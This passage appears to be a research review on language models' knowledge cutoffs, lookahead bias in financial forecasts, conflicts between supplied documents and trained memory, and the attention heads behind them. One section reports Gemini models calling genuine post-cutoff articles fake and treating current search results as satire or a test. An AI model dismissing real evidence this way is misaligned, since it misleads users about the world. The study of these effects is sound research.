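Outsiders have had more success finding out when a model's knowledge ends. A model's effective cutoff is the date up to which it shows knowledge of a given source or subject. In *Dated Data*, Cheng and colleagues (2024) estimate it for one resource at a time, by testing which historical version of, say, Wikipedia a model predicts best. They found that effective cutoffs often differ from the dates developers state, partly because new web crawls contain a lot of old text. With LLMLagBench, Pęzik and colleagues (2025) instead ask models about dated events and look for the point where the scores change.

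FinCutBench uses a similar approach with a standard set of 9,000 questions, 200 for each month from January 2023 to September 2026. Half are in Chinese about the Chinese market, and half are in English about the American one. Each question concerns something that became public that month and that a model could hardly have inferred earlier, such as an interest rate decision. Li and colleagues ask every question three times, without documents or tools, and average the scores by month.

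They then test whether accuracy falls significantly over the period. If it does, they fit a line that starts at a high level, declines steadily and then stays at a low level. The "boundary" is the first month at the low level. They repeat the procedure on 1,000 random resamples of the questions to find out how much the boundary depends on which questions were chosen.

| Model | Developer's stated cutoff | Measured boundary | Middle 90% of resampled dates |
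|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | June 2026 | June 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 February 2026 | June 2026 | March to June 2026 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026, some subjects January 2025 | March 2026 | March to June 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 | June 2026 | March to July 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 | February 2025 | July 2024 to April 2025 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | None found | April 2025 | February to July 2025 |
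| Qwen3.5-122B | None found | December 2025 | February 2025 to January 2026 |

Sol's accuracy fell by 46.8 percentage points between the first and last four months of the comparison period. On the same questions, the accuracy of four older Qwen models, whose training ended before these events, fell by an average of 3.3 points, so harder questions in later months don't explain Sol's decline.

Li and colleagues call OpenAI's cutoff dates relatively conservative because the measured boundaries come two and four months later, but those boundaries mark the end of the decline in accuracy. Sol's accuracy started to fall after November 2025, three months before OpenAI's date, and reached its low level four months after that date, so the stated cutoff lies roughly in the middle of a gradual loss. This would be expected if the web keeps adding text about an event for months afterwards, because the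 training data of a model trained in June would then contain much less about May than about the previous autumn. Anthropic's two dates for Haiku 4.5 fit this explanation. Anthropic says that the model's training data run to July 2025 but that its knowledge is reliable only to February, the month in which FinCutBench places the boundary.

Even before the boundary, a model may know very little. Haiku 4.5 answered 37.0% of the January 2025 questions correctly, while random guessing would give 25%. If it guessed whenever it did not know, it knew about one answer in six. Knowledge also ends at different times for different subjects. For Haiku 5.5, the boundary was March 2026 for market movements, June for industry news, and August for economic data and policy. August is the latest date the method could have returned. Deployers who adjust for facts that may have changed since the cutoff would ideally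 use the date for the relevant subject, but no developer publishes such dates in any detail.

### Tests for memorised outcomes

Exact dates matter particularly to financial researchers because they often test forecasting methods on past data. They give a model an old headline and ask what the share price will do next. If the model's training data included the following day's news, the model may reproduce the outcome instead of predicting it.

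Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, measure how far this happens. They give Llama 3.3 70B a company's name, its ticker and a date, and ask whether the share price rose or fell that day. The model may answer "up", "down" or "unknown". The researchers read off the probability of each answer and add the first two:

lookahead propensity = P(up) + P(down)

With no headline in the prompt, any preference for "up" or "down" must come from the weights. For Kodak on 29 July 2020, when its shares rose about 318% after news of a government loan, the model gave "up" a probability of 0.9999. Average lookahead propensity was well above zero in every year up to the model's December 2023 cutoff and close to zero in the year after.

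This establishes that the model remembers, but not that memory affects its forecasts from headlines. To test that, the researchers fit a regression, which in simplified form is:

return = a + b × forecast + c × propensity + d × (forecast × propensity) + error

If d is positive, the forecasts are more accurate for days the model has memorized. The researchers take this as a sign that the forecasts rely partly on memorized data. In their data, a forecast one step more favorable predicted a next-day return 0.21 percentage points higher. A rise of one standard deviation in propensity added 0.067 points to that, or about a third. This added effect disappeared for dates after the cutoff. Forecasts of company investment from earnings calls showed a similar but weaker effect.

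The test requires access only to the probabilities of the model's answers, not to its training data. Its weakness is that the model can answer "unknown". A model that does so as readily as GPT-6 Astra would appear to remember almost nothing, even if it could recall many outcomes when forced to choose.

A model's memory of an outcome also doesn't always affect its forecast. Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Sol to recall companies' quarterly earnings per share. Its answers were close to the published figure for 87% of results announced before its knowledge began to decline, and for 31% of those announced after its boundary. They also asked it to forecast the same earnings from accounts and company guidance available before the quarter began. Compared with an older model on the same questions, Sol's forecasts did not become detectably worse after the boundary. Sol may have relied on the accounts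 in its prompt rather than its memory, though a sample of 50 companies could easily miss a modest effect.

A more thorough solution is to train a model that cannot have seen the outcome. Telling an ordinary model to ignore what it learned after a certain date is not a reliable substitute. In *DatedGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve models of 1.3 billion weights from scratch, with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. Each learned from about 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, an open collection drawn from Common Crawl, and they excluded every page crawled after the model's cutoff. The crawl date is the latest a page's text could have been written, so a page crawled in 2015 may date from the 1990s but can't report on 2016.

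Fine-tuning could have undone this, because developers usually fine-tune on answers from people or recent models, and those answers may reveal later events. Yan and colleagues therefore had a recent model turn each year's documents into questions and answers, using only words from the document and a fixed list of connecting words. A script discarded any pair that contained other words.

They then compared honest and contaminated forecasts on 61,290 headlines. For the honest forecasts, the model whose training data ended the previous year judged each headline as good, bad or neutral for the share price. A rise of one standard deviation in its judgement predicted a next-day return 28.3 basis points higher (a basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point). For the latest model, whose training data covered the same period as the headlines, the figure was 33.0. A rise of one standard deviation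 in the difference between the two models' judgements predicted a further 26.4 basis points. Another family of models with fixed cutoffs, PIT, showed the same pattern, but a third, ChronoGPT, did not.

Models with a clean training cutoff, such as DatedGPT, are far weaker than commercial ones, and nobody can add such a cutoff to a model already trained on later text. For a deployer who needs a capable assistant, DatedGPT is mainly useful for measurement. Its open data would also let a researcher count how often a claim appeared in a model's training data.

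### Fine-tuning and disbelief in the date

A deployer who knew exactly what a model learned in pretraining still could not predict how it would treat a document that contradicts what it learned, because that also depends on the fine-tuning data. Developers disclose even less about fine-tuning data than about pretraining data.

In November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had early access to Google's Gemini 3, whose training data seemed to end in 2024. The model rejected his statement that the year was 2025. When he showed it articles and images from that year, it called them fake and gave reasons. Karpathy then noticed that he had left the search tool off. Once he turned it on, the model looked up the news and accepted the date. He suspected that he had been using an early version with outdated standing instructions, which may partly explain the behavior. But in February 2026, users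 could still find reasoning from Gemini 3 Pro that treated current search results as satire or a test, although its final answers were usually sensible.

People use every released model after its training cutoff, so a model should expect to see documents with later dates, and an old cutoff doesn't justify doubting them. In the odds formula, the prior probability that time has passed is close to one.

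Researchers on Google DeepMind's interpretability team noticed that deleting examples of an unwanted behaviour from the fine-tuning data often failed to remove the behaviour. They looked for the cause in supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a developer trains a model on example prompts and the desired responses. They published the work as an informal update and describe the results as preliminary.

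Gemini 3 Flash tended to disbelieve dates after its usual fine-tuning, while the open model Olmo 3 did not. The researchers took 10,000 random prompts from Olmo's fine-tuning data and prepared several versions of the set with different responses. One version kept the original responses, another used responses from Gemini 3.1 Pro, and others used responses from Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1, two models from other companies. The researchers fine-tuned the same pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on each version and measured date disbelief with 800 requests to summarise documents dated 2026.

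The model disbelieved the dates after training on Gemini's responses, but not after training on Olmo's. The Kimi and GLM responses supported the same conclusion, so the result was not peculiar to Olmo's data. Every run used the same pretrained model and prompts, so the difference must have come from the responses. When the researchers mixed Gemini's and Olmo's responses at random, disbelief rose smoothly with Gemini's share.

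They then separated the prompts that mentioned dates, only about 5–10% of the set, from those that did not.

| Responses to prompts that mention dates | Responses to all other prompts | Date disbelief after training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's | Gemini's | Yes |
| Olmo's | Olmo's | No |
| Gemini's | Olmo's | Yes |
| Olmo's | Gemini's | No |
| None, prompts deleted | Gemini's | Yes, almost unchanged |

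Replacing the responses to roughly 500 to 1,000 of the 10,000 prompts was enough to produce the behaviour or prevent it, but deleting those prompts had almost no effect. A model trained on Gemini's responses to the remaining prompts still learned to doubt the date, apparently by generalising from answers to prompts that didn't mention a date. Olmo's responses to the date prompts must have taught the model something that prevented that generalisation.

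The researchers offer two explanations and cannot yet tell which is right. The responses left after filtering may have led the model to adopt Gemini's general character, which includes suspicion about dates, or they may have contained milder forms of that suspicion, from which the model generalised. Either would explain why a filter that removes only the obvious examples fails.

The experiment used one pretrained model and a sample of Olmo's prompts, so it does not show which examples in Google's own fine-tuning data caused the original problem. The problem may not be specific to Google. In one reader's quick test, two of Google's open Gemma models doubted dates, but not much more than Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B did. The pretrained Gemini model may also have been unusually easy to train to doubt dates, since the swaps did not include a full comparison with other pretrained models.

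The models trained on Gemini's and Olmo's responses shared the same pretraining, so they would have had much the same knowledge up to the same date. Measuring their effective cutoffs would not have let a deployer predict that one would accept a document from 2026 as real and the other would call it fiction. Published summaries of training data would not help much. In its summary, OpenAI states that GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 wrote some of Astra's training data, but not how those models respond to dates after their own cutoffs. A deployer can, however, test the finished model directly by giving it real documents from after its cutoff and checking whether it treats them as real.

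## When a supplied document overrides trained memory

Two well-known experiments with false documents seem to contradict each other. *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021) found that models often ignored the document and gave the answer they had learned. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found that models nearly always gave the document's answer. According to *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026), models kept their trained answer about 47% of the time in the first experiment and followed the document about 96% of the time in the second.

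Both numbers simplify the original results. Longpre and colleagues give 29.5% as the main figure on their poster, and the 96% matches ChatGPT's result in Xie and colleagues' tables, not an average over their eight models. The gap is still wide, and most of it probably exists because the two teams wrote their false documents differently.

### Swapped names and newly written passages

Longpre and colleagues took passages that answered a question and had a program replace the answer wherever it appeared. In a passage about the First World War, the United States now declared war on Taiwan instead of Germany, in April 1917, while the rest of the text stayed as it was. The models were mainly versions of T5, an early language model, which the team had fine-tuned to answer real search queries from a passage. They counted only questions that a model had answered correctly from the unaltered passage,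 and computed

memorization ratio = trained answers / (trained answers + document's answers)

This ratio leaves out the many answers that matched neither the document's answer nor the trained one. The T5 model trained on search queries rarely gave the document's answer more than half the time, but it gave its trained answer in at most 20% of cases. The remaining answers were usually wrong in some other way. Counting every failure to follow the document as reliance on memory therefore overstates the role of memory.

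The ratio depended heavily on what the model had seen in fine-tuning. It was 29.5% for queries in the fine-tuning data and 27.1% for new queries whose answers had appeared there, but only 1.5% for queries whose answers had not. On familiar queries, it also rose with model size, from under 15% in a T5 with 60 million weights to at least 50% in one with 11 billion. Models fine-tuned on less relevant passages also kept their trained answers more often, presumably because they had learned that a passage often doesn't contain the answer.

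Xie and colleagues wanted false documents that were consistent throughout. They had each model answer questions without a document and explain its answers. ChatGPT then wrote a passage supporting a different answer, for example that Jeff Dean, not Demis Hassabis, was chief scientist of Google DeepMind. The researchers dropped any question on which a model changed its answer after reading its own explanation, so the remaining memories were fairly firm. Most of the questions came from PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions on people, places and creative works that records how many people view each subject's Wikipedia page.

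They also tested the same models with swapped names, which makes the comparison much fairer than one between two papers. ChatGPT read a sentence that named London as the capital of the USA and placed the Washington Monument there, but still answered Washington, D.C. ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 were especially likely to keep their trained answer when names were swapped. With the newly written passages, the same models mostly gave the document's answer. When they read two such passages for a PopQA question, they did so between 84% (PaLM 2) and 98% (Vicuna-7B) of the time, excluding the few answers of "uncertain".

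A difference of this kind follows from the odds formula. A sentence that puts the Washington Monument in London is much more likely to come from an editing error than from a real change of capital, so its likelihood ratio is low. A false passage without such clues deserves more weight, because the reader has less reason to doubt it. Some of what Longpre and colleagues counted as over-reliance on memory was therefore the right response, whatever caused it in the model. In an extreme version of their test, the program replaced a number or a date with a name, and the model kept its trained answer at least 83% of the time on familiar queries.

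A newly written passage is also longer than a bare false sentence, which might explain part of its effect. *Memory vs. Context?* tests this on 31 models with published weights. A fluent passage of about 120 tokens that elaborated a false claim raised the probability of the false answer in every model, by a median of 19 percentage points over the bare claim. In the larger Pythia models, an unrelated paragraph about plant cells had about as large an effect. Inserting that paragraph between the false claim and the question raised the share of false answers from 29% to 93% in Pythia-2.8B. In the Qwen3 and Ministral families, the same paragraph often made false answers rarer. Coherent support for the claim was the only addition that made false answers more likely in every family.

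### Confidence and the size of the error

Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, varied how wrong the document was. They wrote nearly 1,300 questions about drug dosages, Olympic records, news, years, names and places, each with a document that contained the answer. For dosages, records and news figures, they multiplied the correct number by each of ten factors between 0.1 and 10. They moved years by up to a century in either direction in 20-year steps. For names and places, they used three increasing grades of error. For example, they changed Bob Green to Rob Greene, Bilgorn Grevalle and Blob Lawnface.

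In a test of six models from the first half of 2024 or earlier, when a model knew the right answer and the document had a wrong one, it adopted the wrong one between 31% (Claude Opus) and 63% (GPT-3.5) of the time. Models did this less often as the error grew, though the effect was not always strong. They were more likely to accept a daily dose 20% above the correct one, which could easily be true, than one ten times too high, which looks like a misprint.

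Three of the models also output the probability of each token they wrote, which the researchers used to estimate how confident a model was before it saw the document. In all six subject areas, the more confident a model was, the less often it adopted the document's answer. The steepest slope was −0.45, a drop of 4.5 percentage points in adoption for every 10-point rise in confidence.

That response is weaker than the odds formula prescribes. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the source is right 80% of the time. The document's answer should get a probability of 80% if memory is undecided, but 31% if memory favours the other answer at 9:1, a drop of 49 points. The comparison is rough, because adoption rates are not probabilities and a model that gives its answer a 90% probability may be right less often than that. But it agrees with Kawada and Kellis's arithmetic experiments,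 in which the prior from memory also received less than its full weight.

### A document alone, and a document after an answer

All the models in ClashEval have since had several successors. In May 2026, Jeripity Venkata ran a similar test on newer models with 450 facts from PopQA, split into three equal groups by their subjects' monthly page views. Subjects in the least viewed group had 27 to 373 views, and those in the most viewed group had 2,893 to 492,490.

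Each model first answered every question without a document, then answered the same questions in three further conditions. In the first, a single false sentence preceded the question, such as a statement that the wrong person had directed a film. In the second, the user's message also reminded the model of its earlier answer. In the third, the model's earlier answer appeared in the conversation as its own reply, and the user then said that a new source disagreed, gave the false sentence and repeated the question. The table gives context-following rates, and its last two columns split the results of the third condition by page views.

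| Model | Document alone | With a reminder | After its own reply | Least viewed third | Most viewed third |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 94.2% | 85.1% | 95.3% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 98.2% | 84.0% | 94.6% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 97.1% | 96.0% | 96.0% | 94.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 80.2% | 53.4% | 64.4% | 43.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 70.0% | 72.5% | 84.6% | 53.8% |

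When the models had not already answered the question, four of the five followed the document almost every time, for both famous and obscure subjects. Llama followed it 94.7% of the time for the least viewed third of subjects and 72.0% for the most viewed third. After giving their own answers, Claude and GPT-5.5 followed the same document about 14 percentage points less often, and nearly all of that drop was on the better-known facts. DeepSeek's rate fell furthest, but about a quarter of its replies in this condition gave neither the document's answer nor the remembered one, so it was often hedging rather than giving the answer it remembered.

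A model's earlier answer comes from its weights and contains no new evidence, so it should change nothing in the odds formula. Other experiments have also found that text gains influence by repeating what the model already remembers. Xie and colleagues showed each model a false passage alongside its own written account. ChatGPT then gave its trained answer 43% of the time and GPT-4 65%, compared with 4% and 9% when both passages were false. With two passages on each side instead of one, ChatGPT's share rose to 63%. *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* (2024) added a model's own wrong answer to the end of the prompt, after the words "Unrelated text". The model then kept that answer more often on every dataset tested, even though the document in the prompt corrected it.

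Jeripity Venkata attributes the drop in the table to the model's commitment to its earlier answer, but the wording of the prompts may also have contributed. The user announces a disagreement only in the final condition. When the document comes alone, nothing signals a conflict, so a model may reasonably treat the question as a reading exercise. A rate of 99% would then mostly reflect how the model understood the task, rather than which claim it considers true. Instructing the model to answer from its own knowledge changed the rates far more than anything in the table.

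### From page views to odds

The preprint also measures the effect of fame with a logistic regression, a method that relates the odds of an outcome to another quantity. For each model, the fitted equation for the final condition is

log(odds of following the document) = a + β × log(page views + 1)

For Claude, β is −0.391, so each additional unit of log page views multiplies the odds of following by e^(−0.391), or about 0.68. Jeripity Venkata does not give the base of the logarithm, but natural logarithms fit the table better than base 10. With base 10, the fitted odds would fall to about a fifth of their value between the least and most viewed subjects in the whole sample. The table implies a larger fall, to about an eighth, between the averages of the bottom and top thirds alone.

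On that reading, the odds that Claude follows the document are 0.41 times as high when the subject has ten times the page views. If Claude follows the document 90% of the time on an obscure fact (odds of 9:1), it would do so 79% of the time on a fact whose subject has ten times the views (3.7:1) and 60% of the time with a hundred times the views (1.5:1). The coefficients for GPT-5.5, DeepSeek and Llama are similar. Gemini's is nominally the largest, but it is not statistically significant under some ways of treating the replies that gave neither answer.

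This is a preprint by a single author, and its design limits what it can establish. Each document is one sentence long, so the study cannot test whether coherent passages persuade better than incoherent ones, even though it uses coherence to explain the difference between Longpre's and Xie's results. A program scored the answers by searching for matching strings of at least six characters, and may have missed short surnames. Most of the facts concern films, books and similar works. The preprint's safety discussion also gives 94.6% as GPT-5.5's following rate for famous facts, but in its results that is the rate for obscure ones.

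Some false answers were also less plausible than others. Because the program drew them at random from answers of the same type, one sentence named an Assyrian king from about 1800 BCE as the father of the American senator Rand Paul. Another credited *Breaking Bad*, which began in 2008, to a director who had died decades earlier. To see how much this mattered, Jeripity Venkata removed all 60 facts on which Llama had resisted the document when it was supplied alone. Without them, the association between fame and resistance in the final condition was about half as strong but still significant.

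Fame may also be a proxy for whether the model knew the answer. Without a document, the models answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly, so many of their trained answers about obscure subjects were probably guesses, which a document should override. In the condition with a reminder, Llama followed the document 83% of the time when its own answer had been wrong and 57% when it had been right. The main regressions do not control for whether the model knew the answer.

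### Facts that change

As mentioned earlier, Augenstein's group found that models resist documents more on facts that change regularly. *DYNAMICQA*, the original study by Marjanović, Yu and colleagues (2024), links this resistance to conflict within the model's memory. Changing facts showed more of this conflict, and facts with such conflict were harder to update with a document.

This is surprising next to ClashEval, where models adopted the document's answer more readily when they were unsure of their own. The studies may differ because ClashEval recorded the model's final answer, while Marjanović and colleagues measured how far the document shifted the probabilities of all the answers a model might give. If a model already spreads probability over several answers, including the document's, reading the document shifts those probabilities less, even when the final answer is the same.

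Another study, MULAN, found instead that changing facts are easier to update than static ones. *Temporal Fact Conflicts in LLMs* (2026) tries to reproduce both results and notes that both teams used only models with about 7 billion weights. It also criticises DYNAMICQA for identifying changing facts by how often people edit Wikipedia, because many of the facts labelled as changing had stayed the same.

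Jeripity Venkata tried a similar count of edits to entries in the database Wikidata and found that it predicted nothing once the regression included page views. This also leaves open whether changeability itself makes models less likely to follow a supplied document, because the facts in PopQA seldom change and the count covered every edit to an entry, not only edits to the fact in question. A deployer who adds fresh documents to correct outdated memory cannot assume that the model will follow them most often on the facts most likely to be out of date.

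### Text that does not contain the answer

A document can displace a correct memory without contradicting it. *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (2026) uses the term "parametric memory suppression" for cases where a model answers correctly without documents but incorrectly when given search results. This was common in some of the tested models and rare in others.

*Understanding the Interplay between Parametric and Contextual Knowledge for Large Language Models* (2024) found, in Jeripity Venkata's summary, that six models disregarded what they knew in more than 60% of cases when a passage was present, whether or not it was relevant. The paper also examined 200 failures by Llama 3.1-70B on questions about invented species. The model had answered these questions correctly without a text, for instance by guessing a species' traits from its name and ruling out the other options, but failed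 when given a text with part of the relevant information. Although the prompt told it to use its own knowledge as well, in 93.5% of these failures it relied only on the text, sometimes after noting that the text was insufficient.

Xie and colleagues gave models a single irrelevant passage on questions where their memory was firm. ChatGPT gave its trained answer only 9.8% of the time and chose "uncertain" 72% of the time. The researchers considered abstaining acceptable because no evidence in the prompt supported any answer. Abstaining is therefore a failure only if the deployer wanted the model to fall back on memory. Llama2-7B did worse under either standard, taking an answer from the irrelevant passage 92.4% of the time. When the prompt also contained relevant passages, both models mostly ignored the irrelevant one.

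Additional text can weaken a document's influence as well as memory's. When Wu and colleagues added four more documents on similar subjects to each prompt, GPT-4o adopted the false answer 38% of the time instead of 58%. But the rate at which Claude Opus adopted correct answers it did not already know also fell, from 90% to 78%.

### Predicting the answer

Across these experiments, models follow a document most readily when it is plausible and consistent and nothing else in the prompt supports the trained answer. The strength of the memory also matters, but a subject's fame is an unreliable measure of it. In *Memory vs. Context?*, 17 of the 31 models kept the capital they had learned in training more often for frequently mentioned countries, but Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B showed no such effect. These two learned from far more text than the older models, so they may have stored even rare facts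 firmly. Alternatively, the researchers' word counts may not match the models' training data.

The form of the question can outweigh all of these factors. In the same study, rephrasing the question without changing the false statement shifted how often a model answered from memory by up to 80 percentage points according to the abstract, or 95 according to the results section. Training after pretraining also had inconsistent effects. Compared with their pretrained versions, Qwen3 models answered from memory less often, by an average of 13 points, while Ministral Instruct models did so more often, by 21. A context-following rate therefore applies to a model with a particular prompt and set of documents, and may not hold for another product that uses the same model.

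Invented conflicts also don't represent ordinary use very well. Augenstein describes her group's tests on real claims, using documents returned by a search. The documents rarely contradicted the models' memory, and the models went against a document less often than artificial tests suggest. They made more use of documents that resembled the question or came from fact-checking sites, which tend to be direct and assertive, and less use of long documents. No single feature predicted when a model would fail to use a document.

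### Following a document and being right

A high context-following rate is good only if the documents are accurate. Wu and colleagues report results separately for cases where only the model's memory was right and cases where only the document was right. On an equal mix of these cases, a model that always followed the document would score 50%, and so would one that always ignored it and answered from memory.

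| Model | Followed the document when only memory was right | Followed the document when only the document was right | Correct on an equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31% | 90% | 74% |
| GPT-4o | 61% | 90% | 62% |
| GPT-3.5 | 63% | 84% | 54% |
| Llama 3 | 53% | 79% | 50% |

Claude Opus and GPT-4o followed correct documents equally often, but Claude was more accurate because it rejected more of the wrong ones. A test that used only correct documents would not have shown this difference. Llama 3 followed wrong documents less often than GPT-4o did, yet did no better than a fixed rule, partly because it often gave an answer that matched neither the document nor its trained memory.

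These results also give a rough estimate of how often supplied documents must be correct to improve a model's accuracy, using the threshold from Kawada and Kellis, (G − P⁻) / (P⁺ − P⁻). GPT-4o was right 46.7% of the time without a document (G) and 94.1% with a correct one (P⁺). With a wrong document, it kept a correct memory in about a third of cases, so it was right about 15% of the time (P⁻). The threshold is therefore 40% for GPT-4o and 29% for Claude Opus, which resisted wrong documents better.

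How often a document must be right to be worth supplying varies far more between subjects. GPT-4o correctly answered 63% of the questions about Olympic records from memory, but only 9% of those about the news, whose answers came from articles published after its training. If it kept its correct answers at the same rate in both subjects when a document contradicted them, a document about records would have to be right 59% of the time to be worth supplying, and a news document only 6%.

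Wu and colleagues also found that GPT-4o became more accurate when it followed documents less. They had it answer each question with and without the document. They then ranked each answer's probability against those of other answers given under the same condition, and kept the higher-ranked answer. Accuracy on the equal mix rose from 61.5% to 75.4%. Wrong documents misled the model in 10.7% of all cases, down from 30.4%, but it rejected a correct document and kept its own wrong answer in 8.5%, up from 2.1%.

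## How the network chooses between memory and context

The experiments described so far compared models' inputs with their outputs. When a developer publishes a model's weights, researchers can also read and alter its activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. Several groups have used this access to find where in the network the answer learned in training competes with the one supplied in the prompt, and to try to control which one the model gives.

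These models are transformers, which turn each token of the prompt into a vector (a long list of numbers) and update the vectors layer by layer. In each layer, attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward block processes each token's vector separately. Both add their output to the vector instead of replacing it. Researchers call the running total the residual stream.

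After the last layer, the model uses the vector at the final token to give every possible next token a score. The odds between two candidate answers depend only on the difference between their scores:

P(Rome) / P(Paris) = e^(score of Rome − score of Paris)

Apart from a final rescaling, each score is the sum of the contributions from the heads and feed-forward blocks. A head that adds 1 to the difference in scores multiplies the odds of Rome by about 2.7. The odds formula works the same way, because multiplying likelihood ratios amounts to adding their logarithms. A transformer could therefore weigh evidence correctly if each source added the right amount. But training determines those amounts, and it rewards only prediction.

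### Two routes to an answer

In *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) studied how GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model from 2019, processes prompts such as "The capital of France is Rome. What is the capital of France?" They disabled parts of the network and measured how the probability of the model's answer changed, using only countries whose capitals the model had learned.

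In the early layers, the feed-forward blocks seem to add related information to each word's vector, so that the vector for "France" comes to contain something about Paris. Disabling these blocks had a large effect on the answer, while disabling the late ones had almost none. Attention heads then carry the relation ("capital of") to the final token, followed by the country. Attention heads also retrieve the answer, mostly in the second half of the network.

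The model gets the answer Rome from the word "Rome" in the false statement, and the answer Paris mainly from the word "France". When the model was about to answer Paris, blocking the final token's access to "Rome" made Paris more probable, and blocking its access to "France" in the false statement made Paris less probable. The false statement therefore also helps the model recall the true answer, because it repeats the country's name.

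When the prompt contained both a true and a false statement, GPT-2 XL gave the true capital 97.6% of the time. It copied Paris from the true statement and no longer extracted it from "France". This may partly explain why text that repeats what a model remembers had so much influence in the tests described earlier.

*Memory vs. Context?* looked for the same competition in its 31 models by decoding the vector after each layer as if that layer were the last. In every family, the two answers separated clearly only in the second half of the network. The study also suggests that small models can copy crudely. Changing "is" to "is not" in the false statement had little effect on how often Pythia-160M preferred the city named in the statement, but lowered that rate by 42 percentage points in Pythia-12B.

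### Memory heads and context heads

In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) calculated how much more each of Pythia-1.4B's 384 attention heads added to the score of the capital learned in training than to the score of the one supplied in the prompt. They used 100 prompts that the model had answered with the learned capital and 100 that it had answered with the supplied one. Some heads consistently added more to the learned capital's score, and the researchers called these memory heads. Others consistently added more to the supplied capital's score, and they called these in-context heads (later papers say context heads).

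The researchers then multiplied the output of the most influential memory head by −0.7, which reverses its effect, and tested all 62,992 combinations of a country and a false capital. The share of supplied answers rose from 26% to 86%, and the share of trained answers fell from 43% to 4%. Amplifying the same head had a smaller effect, raising the share of trained answers only to 50%, perhaps because the facts are stored largely in the feed-forward blocks, which they did not alter.

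This head handled geography, not memory in general, although it had looked like a switch between memory and context, at least in one direction. The words it promoted most strongly were largely geographical. The researchers also tried the same setting on CounterFact, a dataset of facts from many subjects, such as which company developed a computer chip. There, the model gave fewer answers from either its training or the context, and more invalid ones.

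Jin and colleagues removed several heads at once, choosing them with path patching, a technique that isolates one head's effect from that of the others. In eight models, the largest being Llama 2 13B, removing context heads raised the average share of answers about capitals that came from training from 49.7% to 93.7%. Removing memory heads raised the share that came from the context from 50.3% to 88.8%. Removing the heads they had found with capitals also worked for questions about countries' official languages.

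### Heads that switch roles

These results came mainly from tests in which a single false sentence contradicted the model's memory. In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) also used coherent paragraphs that argued for the false answer. They silenced attention heads in Gemma-2b one at a time and measured how the probability of each answer changed. The table shows the changes, in percentage points, for the four heads that looked most like memory heads in the single-sentence test, because silencing them raised the probability of the supplied false answer most.

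| Head silenced | Supplied answer, after a sentence | Supplied answer, after a paragraph | Trained answer, after a sentence | Trained answer, after a paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 8, head 0 | +18 | +4 | −3 | −3 |
| Layer 15, head 6 | +16 | +8 | −4 | −4 |
| Layer 9, head 3 | +13 | −17 | −8 | +9 |
| Layer 13, head 5 | +11 | −13 | −3 | +7 |

When the prompt included the paragraph, silencing either of the last two heads made the trained answer more probable, so these heads were acting as context heads. A head's effect depends on the vectors that reach it, and a longer prompt changes those vectors. The same head can therefore contribute to both answers, which Li and colleagues call the superposition of contextual information and parametric memory.

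Changes to several heads can also interfere with each other. After a false paragraph, the trained answer had a probability of 3%. Silencing the head with the largest effect raised it to 12%, and silencing the top three raised it to 24%. Silencing the top ten raised it to only 14%, although silencing each of the ten alone had raised it. Changing an early head alters the input to later ones, which may then behave differently than they did when tested individually.

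Li and colleagues use a simplified mathematical model to explain how training could produce such heads. A two-layer transformer learns two tasks, recalling the fact that belongs to a subject and copying the token that followed an earlier appearance of a trigger word. The tasks never conflict in training, and the same head in the second layer learns both. When a prompt later calls for both at once, the model gives the trained answer if

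e^(C₂) × C₄ > e^(C₁) × C₃

Here C₁ is how strongly the head attends to the token it could copy, and C₂ is how strongly it attends to the subject. C₃ and C₄ are how strongly it then promotes the copied token and the stored fact, respectively. If C₃ and C₄ are equal, raising C₁ by 1 makes the copied answer's signal about 2.7 times as strong. The constants depend on factors such as the learning rate and the number of training examples for each task. The inequality has no term for whether the supplied statement is true.

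The same paper proposes a remedy called JuICE ("Just Run Twice"). It selects a few heads for which the same adjustment helps with every type of prompt, then runs the model twice. The first run records those heads' outputs without adjusting the network, and the second adds scaled copies of them. This avoids relying on outputs that earlier adjustments have distorted. The researchers selected the heads using four examples about capitals and tested them on six subjects, including athletes, authors and company founders. The table shows the average share of answers in which Gemma-2b correctly gave what it had learned in training.

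| Method | No conflict | False sentence | False paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered model | 78.1% | 11.3% | 0.2% |
| Instruction to answer from memory | 78.1% | 29.6% | 10.5% |
| Jin and colleagues' head removal | 61.2% | 41.1% | 42.4% |
| JuICE | 79.1% | 75.3% | 73.4% |

Removing heads lowered accuracy by 17 points when there was no conflict, a drop that a test using only conflicts would not show. JuICE avoided this drop, and its heads also worked outside geography. JuICE can also favour the supplied answer, which raised average accuracy on five other datasets from 45.0% to 66.2%. Someone has to choose in advance which source JuICE should favour and tune the strength of the adjustment on sample questions.

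### A single direction in the residual stream

Researchers can also change the residual stream that all the heads contribute to, instead of adjusting individual heads. In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on false paragraphs, each with a question and an instruction either to ignore the context or to use only the context. Their measure, pair accuracy, counts a question as correct only if the model gives the right answer under both instructions.

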